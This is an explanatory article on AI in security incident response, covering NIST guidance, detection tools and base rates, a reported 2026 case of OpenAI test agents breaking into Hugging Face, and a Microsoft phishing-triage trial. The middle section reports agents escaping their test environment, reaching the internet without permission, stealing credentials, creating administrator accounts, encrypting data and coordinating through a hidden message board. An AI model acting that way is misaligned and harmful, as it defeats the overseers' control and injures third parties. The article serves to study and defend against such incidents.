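# AI in security incident response, from detection to recovery, and its fairness and transparency

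## How organisations respond to a breach, and where machine learning is used

Incident response is the work of detecting a breach of computer systems, containing it, removing the attacker and restoring the systems. Most large organisations give this job to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their systems and handles security alerts. Some companies staff their own SOC, while others pay an outside firm to cover nights or do all of the work. Research on software that detects intrusions goes back to about 1980, and some of the early programs learned from data what normal use looked like.

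*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of "incident" from a federal statute. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or one that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. This covers an intruder using stolen credentials and an employee ignoring the acceptable-use policy, so the same team uses the same tools to investigate both outsiders and colleagues.

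### A stolen password

In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk in a company's accounts department gets an email that looks like a notice from the IT desk, follows the link and types a password into a fake sign-in page. At two in the morning, someone uses the password to open the clerk's mailbox from a country where the clerk has never worked. The intruder finds the login for a file server in an old message. An hour later, the intruder has given administrator rights to an ordinary account, is copying customer records off the server and is looking for other machines to reach. The next step may well be ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment.

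Computers, networks and accounts constantly produce telemetry, which is a record of activity such as sign-ins, program starts and file transfers. Detection means noticing the few records that matter. A tool may raise an alert, a message that some activity may be an attack, or a person may report something suspicious, such as an odd sign-in page. When Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked security staff what triggers a response from their team, 86% named alerts from individual computers, 78% named automated alerts from collected logs and 77% named reports from users.

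The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which need attention first. An analyst looks at the two o'clock sign-in and asks whether the clerk is travelling, whether the account has ever connected from that country, and what it did after signing in. The change to administrator rights confirms that the alert is real. The analyst then has to work out which systems, data and people the breach affected, a job known as breach scoping. Nelson and colleagues rank this among the hardest parts of the work. A team that checks only the machine it already knows about can leave the intruder active on others indefinitely.

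Containment is stopping the attack from spreading. Here it would mean disabling the two accounts and disconnecting the file server from the network. However, the accounts department cannot work without the server, and a hasty shutdown can destroy evidence. Disconnecting a machine can also cause damage. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the 2012 edition of the same guidance, gives the example of a malicious program that regularly contacts another computer and encrypts or overwrites the whole disk when the contact fails. To gather evidence, some teams instead let the attacker continue inside a sealed-off decoy. NIST advises them to talk to their lawyers first, because an attacker left active may break into something else.

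Once the spread has stopped, the team turns to eradication, which means removing the attacker's access and tools and closing the way in. Resetting the clerk's password is not enough if the intruder has created a second account, so the team has to find every affected machine before it can clean any of them with confidence. The last step is recovery, which returns systems to normal, trusted operation. The team checks that the backups are clean, restores files from them, brings essential services back in the right order and watches the restored systems for a while. Nelson and colleagues say the team may need to replace the hardware if the attacker is very skilled and some of their methods remain unknown.

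### The NIST cycle, 2012 and 2025

NIST's 2012 guide, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 2, divided incident response into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. A team cleaning one infected computer often discovers another and goes back to detection. When the incident is over, the team writes up its cause and cost and uses the lessons to prepare for the next one.

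Revision 3, published on 3 April 2025, no longer uses the cycle to organise its guidance. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, so a separate group of specialists could treat response as an occasional job. Incidents now happen often, and recovery can take weeks or months, so an organisation that saves its lessons for the end learns them too late. The new edition therefore ties response to the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The last three make up the response itself, and the first three are ongoing work that supports it. Lessons from all six can feed into Improvement, a category within Identify, at any time.

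| Phase in the 2012 guide | In the clerk's case | Functions in the 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Backups, logging, staff training, rules on who may shut down a server | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | The alert on the night sign-in, triage, breach scoping | Detect; Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Disabled accounts, an isolated server, removal of the second account, restored files | Respond, Recover; Identify (Improvement) |
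| Post-incident activity | The written review and the changes that follow from it | Identify (Improvement) |

Revision 3 also no longer describes how to do the work in detail, on the grounds that techniques change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one static document. The 2012 edition, though superseded, describes more fully what a responder does hour by hour, and its phases are still convenient for identifying which tasks machines have taken over.

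### The tools

The records of the clerk's case are in at least three places: the mail system, the file server and the directory that holds account rights. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects such logs in one place and applies rules and filters to them. It lets an analyst see the sign-in and the change of rights side by side, and it keeps a copy that the intruder cannot easily delete. However, it covers only the systems whose logs it collects. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), issued jointly with US and other agencies, describes an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers and cannot see what happens on the other two.

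Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that runs on endpoints, meaning laptops, phones and servers. Young (2021), in the White House memorandum *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*, defined it as continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data together with rules-based automated response and analysis. EDR would probably notice the intruder's tools on the file server and could isolate that machine. It has much less evidence to work with when someone opens a cloud mailbox with the correct password. Maxim Deweerdt, an incident responder who comments in Crowley's report, finds that most teams have engineered their endpoint coverage but only assume that they cover identity.

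Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which are scripts that people write in advance for particular kinds of incident. For example, if an account signs in from a new country and gains administrator rights within an hour, a playbook might disable it, end its open sessions and page the analyst on duty. A playbook need not use machine learning, and it takes the same steps even when it has picked out the wrong person. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly tuned platform can mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate the user, and it considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

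Behaviour analytics learns a person's or device's usual activity and scores departures from it. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, the company's Sentinel product builds profiles of users, computers and applications over time and against groups of peers. Microsoft says these profiles cover periods ranging from 10 days, for uncommon activities, to six months. Its examples of what such a system flags include unusual sign-ins and unusual changes to access rights, which makes this the tool best suited to the clerk's case. It would also flag legitimate but unusual activity, such as a colleague logging in while on holiday.

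### Four kinds of machine learning

Engineers train a classifier on files, emails or log entries that people have already marked as malicious or harmless, adjusting the model until its scores separate the two groups. The team then sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. Older signature detection looks for exact patterns of known attacks that people have written down, so it misses anything that does not match. A classifier can generalise to variants, but it still depends on its training examples, and an attack unlike any of them may score as harmless.

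Anomaly detection works without labels by modelling normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. Behaviour analytics uses the same principle. It can catch a new kind of attack, or an insider who abuses legitimate rights. But plenty of harmless behaviour is also unusual, and a patient attacker can gradually shift the baseline until the intrusion looks normal. NIST wrote in 2012 that it is difficult to detect incidents accurately with most profiling techniques, and told teams to use profiling as one of several methods.

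A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that can read logs, answer questions and write commands. An analyst might use one as an assistant, pasting in an obscure command from the file server to ask what it does, or requesting a draft of the incident summary. When an LLM fails, it typically gives a wrong answer in fluent prose. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* reports that in a 2026 SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, two-thirds recalled AI guidance misdirecting them at least once in the past year, and 9% recalled it happening more than twenty times.

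An AI agent is a system built on an LLM that chooses its own steps and uses tools such as log searches. Given the alert on the clerk's account, an agent might query the sign-in history, look up the foreign address, check which other accounts used it, follow one of them to the file server and write a verdict. It could also disable the account, if the organisation has given it permission. An agent's early mistake affects every later search, so the analyst sees a long, coherent investigation of the wrong thing, whereas an assistant's mistake is usually one bad answer that the analyst can look at.

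In *Cybersecurity Operations*, a survey by the security company Darktrace, 77% of respondents said their organisation's security tools used generative AI or LLMs. The figure was 67% for both agents and models trained on selected data, and 35% for models trained on unlabelled data. Buyers may not always know which technique a product uses, so the last figure could well be too low.

### Why most alerts are false

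Suppose the clerk's company produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 10 true alerts (99% of 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,990), so even with these low error rates, roughly one alert in a hundred is real.

Two measures keep these things apart. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 99%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks, here about 1%. A false positive is harmless activity treated as an attack, and a false negative is an attack treated as harmless. With the base rate standing for the share of all events that are malicious, Bayes' theorem gives

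precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate in the example is 0.00001. The formula multiplies recall by this number, so improving recall barely raises precision. A detector with 100% recall and the same false-positive rate would still have a precision of about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would raise precision to about 50%.

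In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, about 98% would be false.

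Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person will tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. This evidence is the weakest part of his case, though current workloads are consistent with it. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated.

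A team can reduce false alerts by requiring two detectors to flag the same event. If both have the rates above and their errors are independent, false alerts drop from about 1,000 a day to about one, while recall drops only to 98%. This is why a team would join the foreign sign-in to the change of rights before waking anyone. Real errors are seldom independent, however. An employee who starts a new role in another country signs in from an unfamiliar place at an unusual hour and receives new rights, all in the same week. Combining signals removes most false alerts, but the remaining ones are concentrated on people whose circumstances have changed.

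### How much to delegate

An organisation can give an AI system three degrees of authority. The system may only advise, ranking alerts or drafting a finding while an analyst decides what to do. It may prepare a step, such as disabling the clerk's account, and carry it out once someone approves. Or it may act alone and inform the team afterwards. One product can work at all three levels, depending on the action. For example, it may quarantine a malicious file automatically but require approval before acting on a server.

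Speed is the main argument for letting a machine learning system act without human approval. Matt Bromiley, an incident responder and SANS instructor, told Help Net Security about an intrusion in which the attacker went from exploring the network to spreading through it within minutes. That stage is normally slow, and defenders rely on the delay. Waiting for a person to approve each response doesn't help much at that pace. The argument against automatic action is that attacks are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. In the example above, a rule that disabled an account after every alert would act on about 1,000 harmless events a day to stop 10 malicious ones. Automatic action makes sense for the few detections with very high precision, and for steps that a person can quickly undo.

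In NIST's current guidance, Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, and recommend that human responders always be able to choose containment steps manually. Requiring human approval can provide less oversight than it appears to, though. Someone who confirms two hundred prompts in a shift may stop reading them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough, can then let a system that needs approval act, in effect, on its own.

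SANS (2026) found that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. These figures may be higher than for employers in general, because many of the 444 respondents came from security firms, banks and technology companies. Crowley worries that, without a defined workflow, analysts use the tools on their own initiative and produce results they cannot validate.

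### Who is affected

Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring personnel activity and technology use at all times, including "anomalous user activity or unusual patterns of activity". A false positive can lock employees or other users out of their accounts on a working day, or put their names in an incident file. NIST recommends restricting who can read incident records because they may identify users who have done something inappropriate.

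False negatives mostly harm the customers whose records the intruder copied. These customers see no alerts and have no account to lose, but they depend on the team scoping the breach correctly. If the team or its software overlooks the file server, nobody warns them, and they learn of the theft when someone misuses their data.

Analysts are accountable for the decisions they make using machine learning software. An analyst who overrules the software and closes a genuine alert will have to explain why, as will one who accepts its assessment and locks out a finance director during a payment run. To explain either decision, the analyst needs the evidence behind the software's score as well as the score itself. The employer may also need that evidence, because European law gives people certain rights over automated decisions about them.

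## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to the test. The campaign lasted from 9 to 13 July, and the agents took credentials, private code and a small amount of customer data.

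The *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Hugging Face also used AI to detect the intruder and then to work out what it had done.

### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It attributes the detection to a pipeline in which an LLM reads security telemetry and tries to separate real signals from daily noise. The pipeline flagged the compromise by connecting several signals. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, writes for SANS that the early reconnaissance consisted of low-confidence probes, each too weak to trigger escalation.

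A SIEM rule can also connect weak signals, but only in combinations that someone has already specified. An LLM can read records in different formats and judge whether they are related, which may have helped against an intruder that attempted thousands of actions. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no false-positive rate for the pipeline, so this success is weak evidence of how accurate LLM triage is in general.

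Detection was also slow. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut the intruder's network access. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday. By 22:43 that day, a stolen credential had given them administrator rights over several internal clusters, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later report by the IT company noze. A responder who noticed the first command immediately would have had about six and a half hours to prevent that.

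Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. That would put detection on the Saturday. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday. Both could be true. According to noze's summary, several monitoring tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but their severity stayed too low and they were not connected in time. The tools may well have flagged activity on Saturday that nobody recognised as an intrusion until much later.

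Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this did not reliably happen before. About two-thirds of the attackers' recorded actions fell on that Saturday and Sunday, according to the daily counts in noze's summary. Other defences limited the damage. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, although the agents still read one secret that contained 136 keys.

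Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. This would help with the base-rate problem. No employee has a reason to use a fake credential, so an alert that someone has tried one is almost always real, however rare attacks are.

### Rebuilding the timeline

Once the team had cut off the intruder, it had to determine the extent of the breach. Hugging Face ran LLM-driven agents over the full log of the attackers' actions, more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file names or network addresses that a team can search for on other machines. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

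The company explained the method more fully on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints the summary. While stopping the intrusion, the team had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The team matched those logs to the commands the agents had run, and then to Hugging Face's server records. This produced about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters.

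The agents had split and encrypted the code and data they moved around, so much of the material was unreadable at first. The LLM deciphered most of it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and the team found four times as many after working out the encryption. If the team had relied on the simple search, the credentials it missed might have remained usable. The LLM made the scoping more complete as well as faster.

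The claim about speed is harder to assess because it is Hugging Face's own estimate, and the company did not run the same analysis by hand for comparison. The investigators also held the attackers' own logs, and the agents had left encryption keys behind, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. A careful human intruder would probably leave neither. But Lee describes logs in which the evidence was mixed with agent monologues and code from the test that looked like malicious software. Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud systems was a simulation, and Hugging Face said that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The investigators therefore had to find the few actions that mattered among thousands that had changed nothing.

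An LLM can invent a plausible step in a timeline, so the team needed evidence from outside the model. Some came from matching the agents' logs to the company's server logs. Two conclusions did not depend on the attackers' logs. Network flow records ruled out bulk extraction from an internal database, and published software packages still matched their expected digests, which are fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. Outside forensic specialists also worked on the case.

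The best check on Hugging Face's account is the investigation by OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. Both companies found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage, but their timelines differ in places. Hugging Face dates the first command with full administrator rights on the outside machine to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed administrator access on what appears to be the same machine is at 11:34, seven and a half hours later. Hugging Face's first accounts also gave little idea of how many agents took part, and its July summary refers to "the agent". METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later counted about 700 agents that had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

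Hugging Face concluded that the agents had accessed customer content in five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. Dubach warns that finding no bulk extraction in the logs the company reviewed does not prove that no data left, and that the agents had permission to change source code, even though no unauthorised change reached the public. How far owners of data outside the five datasets can be reassured depends on how complete those logs were.

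### Refusals by hosted models

Hugging Face turned to the LLM GLM-5.2 for this work after first trying leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to noze, the filters treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one. Hugging Face did not name the models on 16 July, but Tom's Hardware identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model.

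A filter has trouble with such requests because a responder and an attacker can submit the same text. Both may paste in an exploit and ask what it does. Telling them apart depends on who is asking and why, and an attacker can lie about both.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. Because the model's parameters are published, the team could run it itself, and no provider could block the requests. Running it in house also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Even if a hosted model would answer the requests, sending another company a log full of working passwords during a breach is risky.

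Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. It could improvise more easily than most companies because hosting models is its business. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a small organisation could do the same, and another replied that four "sparks", apparently small desktop AI computers, would be enough to run GLM-5.2.

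The providers also have a case, which OpenAI makes in the August report by pointing to what its agents did without safeguards. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It found that those filters would have flagged the agents' output in the test as unsafe. It also reran the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

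The second result is more encouraging for responders. Telling an agent to stay within its task should not stop it from decoding a log, so a provider might relax its filters for defenders and still keep most of its protection against runaway agents. But such instructions do little to stop people who want to attack someone, which is part of the reason the filters exist. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it passed its feedback to the providers.

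Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told WNYC that the attack had strengthened his belief in wide access to open models for defence (*OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). Their argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, which seem to include log analysis, because filters on hosted models inconvenience defenders and barely slow attackers. Where hosted models are clearly better, for example at finding new flaws, a filter can still deny attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere.

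Providers could verify the identity of security teams in advance and relax the filters for them. OpenAI does not propose this in its August report. The report's action plan covers the company's own research environment, monitoring, model training and incident process. Jessica Hebenstreit, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), criticises OpenAI for urging defenders to learn from the incident without telling them what they can do. She thinks it should have funded a public working group on new practices and controls.

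Lee doubts that special access would be enough: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A team would need approval before the breach, and its logs would still go to an outside company. Hosted models can also become unavailable for other reasons. Tom's Hardware notes that US export controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June. Axios, in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, which could take away the kind of open-weight fallback that Hugging Face had used.

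### Eradication and recovery at Hugging Face

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their access and rebuilt the compromised servers. It revoked the credentials it knew the agents had taken and began to replace others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what software may run on its clusters.

The cleanup was much larger than the customer data involved would suggest. iTnews, drawing on the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, reports that the team replaced every credential, dismantled the compromised clusters and rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered harmless code from the hacking test around the network, and it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence. Whenever the responders could not tell the two apart, they rebuilt the system.

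The LLM analysis could date events and list credentials, but it could not always show that a machine was safe to keep. Lee thinks it is better to rebuild from trusted copies than to reconstruct an attack path that the attacker may have partly faked. Rebuilding is also the safer choice because an unnecessary rebuild wastes some hours of work, while a missed rootkit can let the intruder back in.

Hugging Face recommended that users replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts, although it had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

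### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside the company's research systems. Responders traced the activity to a run of the same hacking test, ExploitGym, and began to stop the test at 17:37.

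In those five and a half hours, the agents in that run did serious damage inside OpenAI. At 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. They then gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows how little time a team may have after an alert when the intruder is an AI agent.

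On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Hugging Face replied that the credentials no longer worked because someone had used them in the breach. Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

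Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI staff found the evidence slightly earlier, in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI said that the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. In both versions, OpenAI recognised its role only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, called in law enforcement and told the public.

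OpenAI began containing the intrusion in the early hours of 20 July. Responders shut down six groups of programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They wiped and reinstalled the servers they knew to be compromised and started to rebuild the affected clusters, database and storage. They also blocked the hacking test from running anywhere in the company and at first cut off all outbound network access from the systems that run such tests.

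OpenAI could also switch off the attacker, which few victims can do. It reported shutting down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the attack. On 29 July, ten days after the first alert, it found and shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

### The public accounts

| Date (2026) | Who told whom | What they said |
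|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face to the public | AI agents of unknown origin had reached some internal datasets and credentials; the review of customer data was unfinished; law enforcement knew |
| 20 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face | OpenAI's test agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI to the public | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had carried out the attack during a test |
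| 27 July | Hugging Face to the public | A detailed timeline; five customer datasets accessed |
| 30 July | Hugging Face to the public | Corrections on the role of third parties |
| 26 August | OpenAI to the public | The full technical report, including earlier warnings |

Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion within three days of cutting off the intruder and said clearly what it did not yet know. It told users that it was still assessing the effect on customers and would contact anyone affected. Separate legal duties to notify people apply when a breach exposes personal data.

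The company's later report gave users a more definite answer, but it too needed changes, which Dubach lists. Hugging Face first gave the duration of the whole campaign, about four and a half days, then clarified that the agents had been inside its systems for about two and a half. It corrected its description of the datasets, saying only that they appeared to be connected with test solutions. It also clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test. Dubach regards dated corrections like these as good practice because readers can see what a company knew at each point.

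OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July left more questions unanswered. Three days later, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for fuller disclosure. According to OpenAI's own figures in the August report, the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Legal responsibility is unsettled. Schneier asked on his blog why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI the week the company published its technical report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents.

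### The warnings OpenAI missed

According to the August report, around 26 May, weeks before the intrusion, an internal OpenAI team saw a test agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another in a shared software service. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in the hacking test and found that the agents were using the shared service to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

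On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and knocked it offline. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's developer. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again on 8 July. No alert led OpenAI to stop them until 19 July.

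The monitoring software worked on both 27 June and 5 July. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the source of the activity but judged it acceptable, probably because it came from a test that the company had approved. On 5 July, they repaired the service and let the test resume. Nobody connected the observations. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July, although another team had seen it in May. IANS recommends that organisations define in advance when an AI agent's unexpected behaviour counts as an incident. With such a rule, the on-call staff would not have had to decide for themselves whether scanning the network was a normal part of a hacking test.

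OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It is extending an automated system that monitors the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule will also interrupt some legitimate research.

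OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for. The page would also have gone to people under the same pressure to keep tests running as the staff who let the test continue in June.

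## Microsoft's trial of an AI assistant for phishing reports

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a correct alert to its source and let the hacking test continue. The opposite failure, in which software labels an attack harmless and people agree, is harder to study in real incidents because nobody investigates an attack that everyone has dismissed. Researchers can instead plant wrong verdicts in an experiment and count how many people notice. Bono (2025) did this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, using phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files.

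Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, which analysts sort. Large enterprises can receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week, most of them about harmless emails. Microsoft's Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent classifies each reported email as malicious or not and writes a short justification. The agent closes reports of emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the rest. Bono works for Microsoft and ran the trial before the company made the agent generally available.

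### How the trial worked

Bono randomly divided 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft into three groups. The control group (52 people) reviewed emails in random order with no AI. The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict and justification for each email, and the emails it had flagged came first. The "blind" group (59) got the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had arranged it. Comparing the aware and blind groups separates the effect of reordering the queue from the effect of seeing the verdicts.

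The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors for analysts to catch. To make a false negative, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached a justification from a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the justification for a harmless Microsoft 365 message. Bono made ten false negatives this way and five false positives by a similar method.

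Each analyst judged 25 emails: four malicious emails that the agent had flagged, 19 harmless emails that it had cleared, one planted false negative and one planted false positive. The agent's precision and recall in this queue were therefore both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large random samples. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of harmless verdicts were correct, which matched their queue exactly.

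For every email, analysts could open a folder containing screenshots, the message's source text, its links and pictures of the pages they led to. They could not go back and change an answer. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified correctly and one point for each harmless one. Pay for a good-faith attempt ranged from $35 to $85, depending on how each analyst ranked on speed and accuracy combined.

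### More phishing caught per minute

Bono's main measure is the number of malicious emails an analyst correctly identifies per minute:

true positives per minute = (share of reviewed emails that are malicious × share of those the analyst catches) ÷ minutes per email

Control analysts caught 79% of malicious emails. In the original sample, 11.8% of emails were malicious, so an analyst who reads everything finds about 0.09 malicious emails per email reviewed. If a perfect agent showed analysts only malicious emails, and they confirmed 88% of them as the aware group did, they would find 0.88 per email reviewed, more than nine times as many. Aware analysts spent longer on each malicious email, so they would find 6.5 times as many per minute.

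The aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what they would have achieved if they had seen only the flagged ones, which no analyst did. The result depends on how common malicious emails are and how accurate the agent is.

| Malicious share of reports | Agent's precision and recall | Gain in true positives per minute | Part of the gain that comes from sorting the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
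| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

Bono leads with the first row and calls the last one pessimistic. The second row probably best represents Microsoft's own reports, because it combines the share of malicious emails in the sample with the agent's usual accuracy.

In every case, most of the gain comes from sorting the queue. When most reports are harmless, removing the harmless ones saves more time than helping analysts judge each email. Analysts would get most of the benefit even if they didn't know about the agent.

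The agent also raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)), from 0.53 to 0.93, a 77% improvement. Much of this gain follows from the assumed procedure. If a perfect agent passes on only malicious emails, analysts cannot flag a harmless one by mistake, so their precision is 100%. With 80% agent accuracy, the F1 score is 0.77, which is 48% above the control group's. Unaided analysts did not set a high standard, however, as they wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared.

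### When the agent was wrong

| Type of email | Analyst's answer | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly flagged it | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrongly cleared it | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row matters most for safety. When the agent wrongly cleared a phishing email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst saw one such email, so the percentages represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but with groups this small the true gap could be about 12 to 46 percentage points.

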